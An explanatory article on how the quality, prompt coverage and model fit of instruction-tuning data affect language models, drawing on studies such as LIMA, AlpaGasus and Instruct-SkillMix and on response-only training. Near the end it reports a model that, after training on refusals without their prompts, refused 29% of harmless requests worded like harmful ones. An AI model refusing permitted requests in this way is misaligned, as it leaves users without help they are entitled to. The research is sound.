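# Quality versus distribution of instruction-tuning data for language models

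## What instruction tuning is and what can vary in its data

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on pairs of prompts and responses so that it answers requests. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of the output its developers want. These examples can vary in quality, from expert work to machine-written text with mistakes, and in how closely they resemble the requests the model will later receive. Good examples are expensive, so developers have to decide which shortcomings are worth paying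 to remove.

### From continuing text to answering

A base model given the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a sensible prediction, because a request for one recipe could be the start of a list of such requests (*What Broke & Why*, 2026, a practical guide to the later stages of training). *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to separate two things that instruction tuning is supposed to teach: that the prompt is a request rather than a pattern to extend, and what kind of text counts as a good reply.

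Hewitt and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to the other's. Their judge was a language model, and the scoring corrected for differences in response length. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, won 2.4% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned copy of itself, and OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, won 4.7% against its own tuned copy. In both cases, the judge almost always preferred the tuned copy. A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, so these figures don't measure what share of the base models' responses were acceptable.

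The win rate may overstate how much the model changes. Models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Lin and colleagues, whose result Hewitt and colleagues discuss, found that a base model would have chosen the same token as a good response at 77.7% of positions. More than a fifth of the choices would still have to change, and knowing which ones could be hard. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time and still lose every game.

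### What training minimises

The training objective is the average negative log-probability of the response given the prompt:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_j \mid q_j)$$

Here $q_j$ is the prompt of example $j$, $r_j$ is its response, and $n$ is the number of examples. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts to minimize $L$. Special markers in the text show where the prompt ends and the response begins. The model predicts the response given the prompt, but in this standard form $L$ does not measure how well it predicts the prompt itself. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still starts from this formula.

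A model produces a response one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose the response is "Beat four eggs." and the model gives its four tokens, including the full stop, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. The response contributes their sum, 5.55, to the objective. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that average, 4, is the perplexity. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step.

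The formula also determines how strongly each token affects the model. If the model gives the next token in the training text a probability $p$, training raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.875 for a token with probability 1/8 and 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Surprising text therefore changes the model much more than text it could already have written. The objective doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a wrong oven temperature is reinforced as strongly as a right one if the model initially gave both the same probability.

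### Quality, prompt coverage and model fit

People often call all good training data "high quality", but the phrase is vague. In *What is data quality?*, Xie argues that quality is a property of the process that generates the data, not of single examples, and that the way to measure it is to train a model on the output and score that model on the tasks one cares about, holding the model, computing budget and training procedure fixed. Xie gives an extreme case in which the document with the highest quality score on the web appears there a million times. Selecting the million best documents would then yield a million copies of that one document.

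The argument is sound as far as the composition of a dataset goes. But what Xie defines is an overall outcome, better called the value of a dataset, and a low score does not explain itself. The answers may have been wrong, or the prompts irrelevant, or the writing of a kind the model found hard to absorb. These faults have different remedies, so it helps to have a narrower word for each property:

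- **Quality** is how good a single response is as an answer to its own prompt: correct, complete and clear.
- **Prompt coverage** is how well the training prompts, taken together, represent the prompts the model will meet in use.
- **Model fit** is how probable the training responses are under the model in question, before it trains on them. Low perplexity means good fit.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant for home cooks, and "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" is a typical request. A pastry chef writes a response with the right quantities, the steps in the right order and a warning about raw eggs. The response is high quality, and the prompt is the kind the developer needs. The response's model fit is unknown, because the chef may have used wording the model would not have predicted.

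Suppose a cheap language model answers the same prompt in fluent prose but wrongly tells the cook to bake the assembled dessert for forty minutes. The answer's quality is low, but prompt coverage is the same as with the chef's answer because the prompt has not changed. Model fit may well be better than with the chef's answer if the cheap model and the model being tuned learned from similar text and write alike, so a bad answer can be the easiest one to learn.

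A recipe written in the style of a Victorian household manual can be correct and complete, so that any careful reader could cook from it. A model trained on recipe websites would still assign low probability to many of the recipe's tokens, but a model with many old cookbooks in its pretraining data would not. Fit therefore depends on the model as well as the text.

In the last example, the prompt asks for a Python function that finds the longest chain in a list of pairs, and the response is working code. The request comes from a programming dataset that Hewitt and colleagues used. The response is high quality and may also fit the model well, since code is often predictable, but the example adds no coverage of what home cooks ask. It is off-distribution data, meaning that its prompt and response differ in kind from those wanted in use. The Victorian recipe would also be off-distribution if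 the developer wants modern prose, but if the developer wants a Victorian cook, it is on-distribution and only fits the model poorly.

### What a single example leaves open

Training on the chef's tiramisu recipe does not determine what the model should do when someone asks how the US states got their names. The example is consistent with "answer whatever the prompt asks", "always give a recipe" and "always give this recipe". A model following any of these rules could assign the chef's response the same high probability, so the training objective does not favour one over the others. How the trained model responds to the question about the states therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples allow both. Pretraining, the network's architecture and the training method all shape this bias.

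The same holds for the recipe with the baking error, from which the model may learn both that a cooking question gets an ordered list of steps and that tiramisu goes in the oven. The first lesson applies to thousands of later prompts and the second to very few, so the example could do more good than harm. But the model could also generalise from the errors and become careless more broadly. Only experiments can show which happens, because the answer doesn't follow from the definition of inductive bias.

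### How the data changed

Researchers built the early collections from existing datasets for single language-processing tasks, such as classifying text or answering questions about a passage, mostly by adding an instruction. *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* describes the main ones. Natural Instructions drew 193,000 examples from 61 English tasks. The 2021 version of FLAN, a collection from Google, covered 62 datasets with ten prompt templates for each, and it appended a list of permitted answers to classification prompts. Such data is plentiful and its answers are mostly known to be right, but it misses much of what people want from an assistant, since few want one mainly to label sentences. The responses in Natural Instructions are also short, which makes them poor material for teaching longer writing.

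For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used a more expensive method and hired people to write responses. This gave the company full answers to the kinds of request it cared about, but it also made the model depend on who wrote them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists two limits of supervised tuning on labellers' work: the labellers are not representative of users, and the data is almost entirely English.

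Model-written examples came next. Self-Instruct began with 175 seed tasks and showed a version of InstructGPT eight examples at a time, prompting it to write a new instruction, then an input, then an output. This yielded 82,000 examples. *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* reports that the instructions were mostly valid but the outputs were often noisy, so the method widened coverage cheaply at the expense of quality. In March 2023 a Stanford group adapted the method to make Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples from a later OpenAI model, for less than $500. By then, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, dataset builders were turning from standard research tasks towards requests users might make.

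People still wrote some instruction-tuning data. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 prompts and responses, and contributors to the OpenAssistant project supplied 11,000 conversations and 460,000 ratings of their quality. The LIMA project used only about a thousand carefully prepared examples. But developers could now cheaply have a model answer almost any prompts in large numbers, though the answers would carry over that model's mistakes and writing style. The model that writes the responses is usually called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

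### Supervised tuning beside reinforcement learning

Supervised tuning is now usually the first of several stages after pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one such recipe in unusual detail, and they released all the data. For the reasoning version of the model, they ran supervised tuning first, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and finally reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives a reward when its response passes a check or satisfies a judge, and becomes more likely to produce responses like the rewarded ones.

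The supervised stage of the 32-billion-parameter model used about 2.25 million examples, most of them with a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to a final answer. Other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the traces. For many coding prompts the team drew up to sixteen responses from QwQ-32B and kept those that passed automatic tests. This is rejection sampling, and it raises quality without a human reader. Scores after each stage, in per cent, were as follows:

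| Benchmark | Supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (explicit constraints on the response) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (further constraints of that kind) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
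| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The stages after supervised tuning added almost nothing to the MATH score but nearly doubled the IFBench score, mostly through reinforcement learning. In chat, DPO raised the score, but longer reinforcement learning erased the gain. The first scores were taken after supervised tuning, so they don't show how much that stage improved on the base model.

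It is also hard to say where instruction tuning begins. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in a late phase of base-model training to prepare the model for later stages. Their "base model" was therefore trained on answers to people's requests as well as found text. They also trained variants, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to this base model. These variants show that the supervised stage can be skipped, but they start from a model already trained on instruction data.

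Recipes from 2026 keep the supervised stage and add further stages after it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes another fully open model family, reports that every stage raised the average score and that reinforcement learning produced most of the gains in reasoning and instruction following. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) both describe training specialist models after the supervised stage, then merging their skills into one student model. The student writes its own responses, and the specialists score them token by token.

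*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* warns that very long supervised stages can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. How long supervised training keeps helping also seems to depend on the teacher. An earlier model's reasoning scores levelled off after roughly one pass through data generated mainly by DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the new model, taught mainly by Kimi K3, kept improving over several passes. NVIDIA's team suspects that Kimi K3's traces are denser and take a smaller student longer to absorb, but this is only a guess because the student changed along with the teacher.

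## How far a few carefully made examples go

Olmo 3's supervised stage used 2.25 million examples, but other researchers have tuned models on a thousand or fewer and matched or beaten models tuned on far more. If small sets are enough, a developer can afford to have experts write good answers, which it couldn't do for a million examples. Whether they are enough depends on what the model has to learn and on what made the successful small sets work.

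### LIMA and its thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on exactly 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Most came from websites where people had already written good answers. The team took 400 from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language-processing tasks.

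LIMA took its Stack Exchange examples from self-contained questions whose top answer scored at least 10. It excluded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. It also sampled across sites so that the larger ones would not crowd out topics such as cooking and travel. The 200 answers written for the paper keep a uniform tone and often acknowledge the question before answering it. The aim was to collect varied prompts with responses in a similar style.

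Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases and judged LIMA's equal or better in the other 43%. LIMA was equal or better in 46% of cases against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. It also tended to beat a copy of the same base model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers on an absolute scale, they rated half of them excellent, while six failed to do what the prompt asked. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but the two groups had been in close contact, so the test may have suited LIMA better than prompts written by outsiders would have.

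Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model tested possible causes. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples led to higher scores than training on the same number from wikiHow, where all the prompts are "how to" questions. The scores were also half a point higher than with 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples. Enlarging the filtered set up to sixteenfold did not visibly improve the scores. However, the filters selected for style and length as well as votes, so the half-point difference is not due to quality alone.

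A few examples could also repair a specific weakness. LIMA's training set had no multi-turn conversations, and the model handled them poorly. Adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%.

Zhou and colleagues drew the superficial alignment hypothesis from these results. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it which of the formats seen in pretraining to use with people. Pretraining data includes text by both patient tutors and sarcastic forum posters, and on this view tuning only has to select the tutors' style. That would explain why a small set is enough, and why Hewitt and colleagues could get models to follow instructions by training on responses alone. But the success of small sets is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it may seem, since a model might also learn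 something new from a few examples.

### Selecting examples by score or by length

LIMA took a lot of human work, whereas *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to select the data. ChatGPT scored each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5, and the 9,229 that scored 4.5 or more were kept. With GPT-4 as the judge, models tuned on this subset beat models tuned on all of Alpaca on four sets of test prompts. Three people also compared the two 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, and their majority vote favoured the subset model on 63, the full-data model on 33 and neither on 64. A random subset of the same size did worse than the selected one, so the benefit did not come from shrinking the data.

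Even among the selected examples, models improved as Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 3,000 to 6,000 to 9,000 examples, and it took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca set. Filtering also had drawbacks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.78 with the subset and 40.86 with the full set. Filtering by ChatGPT's scores also removed 88% of the coding examples, against 82% of examples overall, and the tuned model showed no advantage in coding.

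Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, then tried a rule that requires no judgement of content. They took the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, which averaged 257 tokens, and tuned Llama-2-7B on them. GPT-4 compared the result with the same base model tuned on three other sets:

| Opponent's training data | Average response in that data (tokens) | Longest 1,000 wins | Tie | Longest 1,000 loses |
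|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 531 | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |
| Alpaca's 1,000 top-scored examples | 64 | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| All of Alpaca | 51 | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% |

Most of the longest responses scored only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have discarded them. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, because the model tuned on LIMA's examples wrote answers of nearly the same length and still lost. The model tuned on the longest set also kept its lead over the two Alpaca-based opponents when Zhao and colleagues forced those opponents to write more. In a human study, they told participants to ignore length, and 71% of 425 preferences favoured the longest set over the full Alpaca set. The human study did not include LIMA or AlpaGasus. Llama-2-13B was the one exception among the base models, with LIMA's examples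 winning by 44.3% to 36.2%.

This result weakens the claim that quality explains the success of LIMA and AlpaGasus, but doesn't refute it. ChatGPT scored the responses for accuracy, so a correct one-line answer can get full marks. A long answer contains more statements that could be wrong, but it is also more likely to be complete, and completeness is part of quality. The score and the length rule may have selected for different parts of quality. The total amount of text doesn't explain the result. The longest set has four times as many response tokens as the top-scored set, but it also beat LIMA's set, which has twice as many as it does, and the full Alpaca set, which has about ten times as many.

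In another experiment, which comes closer to a test, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise each of the 1,000 long responses and write a better one, leaving the prompts unchanged. The fine-tuned model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers became slightly shorter. Because the prompts were fixed, the gain must have come from the responses. But the rewriting changed structure, detail and wording at once, and may also have changed model fit. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is still uncertain which components of a dataset matter most.

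### What poor responses do

The harm done by bad responses is easier to show. *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) made some of its training responses worse on purpose and measured the effect. Its pipeline has GPT-4-Turbo list topics that come up in requests, then the skills each topic calls for. It draws two skills at random and has GPT-4-Turbo write a request that needs both, along with a response. An earlier version took its skills from existing datasets, mainly Alpaca.

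A set of 4,000 carefully made examples cost less than $600, and Llama-3-8B tuned on it reached a length-corrected win rate of 42.76% on AlpacaEval 2.0, just above Claude 3 Opus at 40.50%. Most of the gain came from the first thousand or so examples, and performance had stopped improving by 4,000.

Kaur and colleagues took 2,000 examples from each version and replaced 20% of the responses with long but deliberately sloppy and unhelpful ones, to imitate crowd workers who put in little effort. In a separate test, they replaced 20% with single-paragraph answers. They tuned Mistral-7B on each set. In the results below, MT-Bench is a judge's grade out of 10, and WildBench is a weighted comparison with a reference model's answers, where higher is better.

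| Source of the skills | Training responses | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | all good | 36.18 | 7.20 | −31.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 20% short | 31.61 | 7.32 | −32.27 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 20% poor | 24.60 | 6.90 | −47.50 |
| existing datasets | all good | 31.57 | 7.04 | −43.46 |
| existing datasets | 20% short | 23.93 | 6.69 | −49.85 |
| existing datasets | 20% poor | 0.77 | 5.01 | −47.50 |

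With one bad example in five, the AlpacaEval score fell by about a third with the newer version and by 98% with the earlier one. If the bad examples had made one answer in five worthless and left the others unchanged, the scores would have fallen by only a fifth, to about 28.9 and 25.3.

There are reasons to doubt the near-zero score. On WildBench the same model lost only four points and matched the model from the newer version. Its answers were also well under half as long as before, even though the poor training responses were long. Kaur and colleagues suggest that better data gives some protection against bad data, but say this needs further study. The poor responses were also all poor in the same way, so the model could learn a general habit from them. It can't learn such a habit from a wrong date in an otherwise good answer, so these figures probably overstate the harm from ordinary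 mistakes.

In the same study, better responses and better prompts each made a large difference. Mistral-7B scored 10.09% after training on Alpaca's longest examples with responses by an early version of GPT-4. The score rose to 19.62% when GPT-4-Turbo answered the same prompts, and to 27.48% when GPT-4-Turbo answered prompts from the earlier skill pipeline instead.

### Does more data stop helping?

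Most of this evidence comes from judges comparing chat answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that such comparisons mostly test style, which is what the hypothesis expects a model to pick up quickly. They tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

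$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Each doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, each doubling would raise accuracy by about 15% of its current value. This pattern held up to the largest sets tested, most of which had between 2,700 and 10,000 examples, but it can't continue forever because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

They also tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a dataset of school-level maths word problems. The LIMA-tuned model got 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems right, and the maths-tuned model got 46.5%. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, nevertheless preferred the LIMA-tuned model's responses on 84.4% of these problems and the maths-tuned model's on 0.24%.

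Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the mistakes by type and found that 100 examples removed most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. This contradicts the idea that a small set is enough for any task. It is less clear whether the models gained a new ability. Training and test problems came from the same collection, and a model that makes fewer reasoning errors may only have become more reliable at applying what it learned in pretraining.

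Another experiment tested whether tuning can add knowledge. The team trained models on 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. After this training, the base model correctly answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that needed a further step. A copy first tuned on multi-step questions about other subjects reached 81% and 55%. So the models could learn new facts from tuning, and earlier practice in reasoning made them better at using those facts.

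### Small sets for reasoning and agents

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) revived the case for small datasets in maths, where Raghavendra and colleagues had found them inadequate. The LIMO model, tuned on 817 problems with detailed solutions, scored 57.1% on the AIME competition and 94.8% on MATH. Earlier supervised models trained on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Ye and colleagues say this works only if the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and has room to write out long reasoning. Different starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Raghavendra and colleagues mostly tested base models with fewer than ten billion parameters, while LIMO started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger model that had already been instruction-tuned.

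Finding the 817 problems took more work than the size of the set suggests. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of candidates and dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter maths model could solve in a few attempts. They then ran stronger reasoning models several times on the rest and kept only the problems that these models also tended to fail.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) discusses a similar result, in which 1,000 reasoning examples were enough to match OpenAI's o1-preview. Its explanation is much like LIMA's, that the examples teach the model to express a reasoning ability it already has. It also claims that no amount of later training can draw out a capability that pretraining never supplied. The success of small sets shows that some abilities need little further training, but it doesn't establish this broader claim, because other abilities could need a lot.

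*LIMI* (2025) makes a similar claim for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. It reports a score of 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of such tasks, for a model tuned on 78 examples, against 47.8% for one tuned on 10,000 coding-agent examples. The larger set may have covered the tested tasks less well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of examples.

It is also doubtful that a small set needs such strict selection. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) started from the same model as LIMO and trained it on about 1,000 barely filtered examples, and the resulting model scored roughly 20 points higher than LIMO on AIME. The paper also added text about a persona to the prompts in both training and testing, and it attributes the gain to doing both. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it shows that a model can reach a high score without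 strict selection.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) offers a theory that could reconcile these findings. It derives the error of a model trained on examples that an imperfect selector has picked by difficulty and correctness. In the theory, a small selected set beats the full set under some conditions and loses under others, with a sharp boundary that depends on the amount and quality of the data. The predictions held in experiments on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which is very different from instruction-tuning data.

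### Adaptation measured as program length

Part of the dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with something measurable. They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule $S$ that scores an output. For school maths, an input $x$ is a word problem, and $S$ gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

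$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))]$$

Here $p$ is the probability distribution over inputs. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems unaided would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to read English and plan a calculation. Now give the program free use of a language model with parameters $\theta$, and write $P_\theta$ for a program with that access:

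$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, pretraining supplies most of the information the model needs and adapting it takes little more.

No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that contain a prompt to place before each question, a set of examples to train the model on before it answers, or a small block of extra parameters. They counted the Python script and everything in it toward a program's length, but not software libraries. They assumed the model itself compresses any text, so that a token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is its surprisal in base 2. The response "Beat four eggs." from the earlier example would take 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8 bits. Examples with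 good model fit therefore make programs shorter.

The programs they found were very short. The untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2%. Most of those bytes must be the script. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Instruction following took more bits, a little over ten million (1.25 megabytes). The experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the late phase when Olmo 3's developers mixed in instruction data.

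This lets Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues. Because $\delta$ is part of the definition, a task can be simple at 72% and far more complex at 95%, so a curve that keeps rising with more data no longer counts against the hypothesis. The answer is consistent, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. They also can't measure the other half of the claim, how complex a task is without a model.

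Their measurements are only upper bounds, and some are probably loose. The GSM8K score of the pretrained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, levelled off only with a program of about 50 billion bits, enough to hold a complete new set of parameters. Yet the full training set compresses to about 30 million bits, and a program that contained the data and repeated the training should do about as well. After SmolLM3's developers trained it further, its best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. That further training included GSM8K problems, which may explain part of the change.

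Program length also leaves out what a developer spends to find the program, such as the cost of searching for LIMO's 817 problems.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) and left the rest of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct unchanged. Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while supervised tuning on worked answers raised it to only 83%. With 120 trained parameters, the model scored 95% after reinforcement learning and 84% after supervised tuning.

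Their explanation is based on what the model has to absorb under each method. A worked answer doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so supervised tuning pushes the model to learn the incidental wording along with the logic. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, $k$ attempts at a problem yield at most $k$ bits of useful information, all of it about whether the attempts succeeded. If this is right, a demonstration carries much information that the task doesn't need, and the trained parameters must have room for it.

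The size of the gain is uncertain because the same paper also lists a starting score of 88.2%, taken from another team's evaluation. Measured against that team's baseline, the average over six maths benchmarks still rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the 26 bytes did not give a base model the ability to reason.

### What changes inside the model

A short training program could still change a model deeply. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied six base models and their tuned versions with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. One task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The probes could separate the two kinds well, so the activations contained the information, but the models' own answers reflected it poorly and often ranked the texts the wrong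 way round. On average, training after pretraining made these answers worse. On another task, judging whether statements were true when some contained a negation, this training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

These results largely agree with the hypothesis, because the models' representation of the text changed much less than how they used it to answer. But earlier steps of processing changed too. In the two models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every training stage, performance on the authorship task fell during supervised tuning, and Laubrock traced the drop to the early layers.

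Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news texts to an otherwise identical tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it began tending to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than actual AI messages.

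## How data for the wrong task teaches a model to answer the question

LIMA used only a thousand examples, but they were good answers to varied requests. Cheap data is often for the wrong task, such as writing Python code when the developer wants an assistant for home cooks, which is a more basic fault than having few examples. Such data can still teach a model topical focus, which means treating the prompt as a request rather than as text to continue, staying on its subject, and stopping when the answer is complete.

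A base model can fail to answer a request, stay on topic or stop when the answer is complete. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, it may add a request for a cake recipe instead of answering. It may start on the tiramisu and drift into a story about a holiday in Venice, as recipe blogs do. Or it may write a good recipe and carry on with readers' comments, because the web pages in its pretraining data seldom end where an answer would. Answering, staying on topic and stopping have little to do with cooking, so a model could in principle learn them from examples about something else.

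Hewitt and colleagues found that this happens in practice and called the effect implicit instruction tuning. They got models to follow instructions by training them on responses without prompts, by training them on a single narrow task, and, without any training, by adjusting a model's output with three hand-written rules.

### Training on responses without prompts

In response-only training, the developer deletes every prompt and trains on what remains:

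$$L_{\text{resp}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_j \mid \varnothing)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt. The formula is otherwise the same as for instruction tuning, and the markers that show where a response begins stay in place. The model trains on many good answers without their questions, so it can learn what answers look like but not which answer belongs to which question.

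Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B in this way on LIMA's responses, and compared each with a copy tuned on the same responses together with their prompts. The response-only models won 43.3% of the comparisons for Llama-2-7B and 43.7% for OLMo-7B, averaged over five training runs. The untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%, so removing the prompts lowered the win rate far less than skipping the training did.

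Some information about the prompts might have survived the deletion. The markers contained the words "user" and "assistant", which could have hinted at a conversation. When the neutral letters A and B replaced those words, Llama-2-7B still won 41.8%. The responses could also have contained hints, since 99 of the 1,030 began by restating the question. After GPT-4 rewrote those openings, OLMo-7B won 43.3%, although its results varied more from run to run.

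An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the same idea independently on newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Three students judged the answers to 805 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found the following shares acceptable:

| Source of the training responses | Trained on prompts and responses | Trained on responses only |
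|---|---|---|
| Alpaca's prompts, answered by GPT-4 | 99% | 97% |
| Databricks employees | 96% | 87% |
| LIMA | 93% | 87% |

Only 5% of the untuned model's answers were acceptable. The students had instructions to reject answers that repeated themselves or included unrelated content, so some of the rejected answers may have begun well and then failed to stop. When the students compared the two kinds of tuned Llama model directly, they called most pairs a tie. They preferred the model trained with prompts in 13% to 21% of cases and the response-only model in 4% to 7%.

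The training text doesn't have to answer questions. An and colleagues took 1,000 passages from news articles, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a friendly tone, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. GPT-4 rated the model's answers 3.24 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the untuned model and 3.70 for one trained on LIMA's responses. The news-trained model could explain how bees make honey and how to cook a French omelette, in the concise style of the news passages. However, the rewriting prompt specified an assistant's style, so the training data was not ordinary news text.

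Response-only training can also teach a behaviour that depends on the prompt. An and colleagues added 500 refusals to LIMA's responses, without the harmful requests that had prompted them. Llama-3.1-8B then refused 85% of harmful test requests, up from 38%, while a copy trained on complete pairs refused 77%. But the response-only model also refused 29% of harmless requests that were worded like harmful ones, compared with 13% for the other copy. Mistral-7B refused only 41% of the harmful requests after response-only training, compared with 69% after training on complete pairs. Some information about the deleted requests also remained in the training data, since each refusal included an explanation of what kind of request was being declined.

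### What the base model can already do

If response-only training never shows which answer belongs to which question, the model must get that information from somewhere else. Hewitt and colleagues looked for it in the base model with a response-ranking test. They drew two prompt-response pairs at random, $(q, r)$ and $(q', r')$. The model passes if it gives the prompt's own response a higher probability than the response from the other pair:

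$$p_\theta(r \mid q) > p_\theta(r' \mid q)$$

A model that ignored the prompt would pass half the time. On pairs from Alpaca, instruction tuning did not improve the ranking. The untuned Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time, and the copy tuned on LIMA passed 77.4%. The figures for OLMo-7B were 74.5% and 74.3%.

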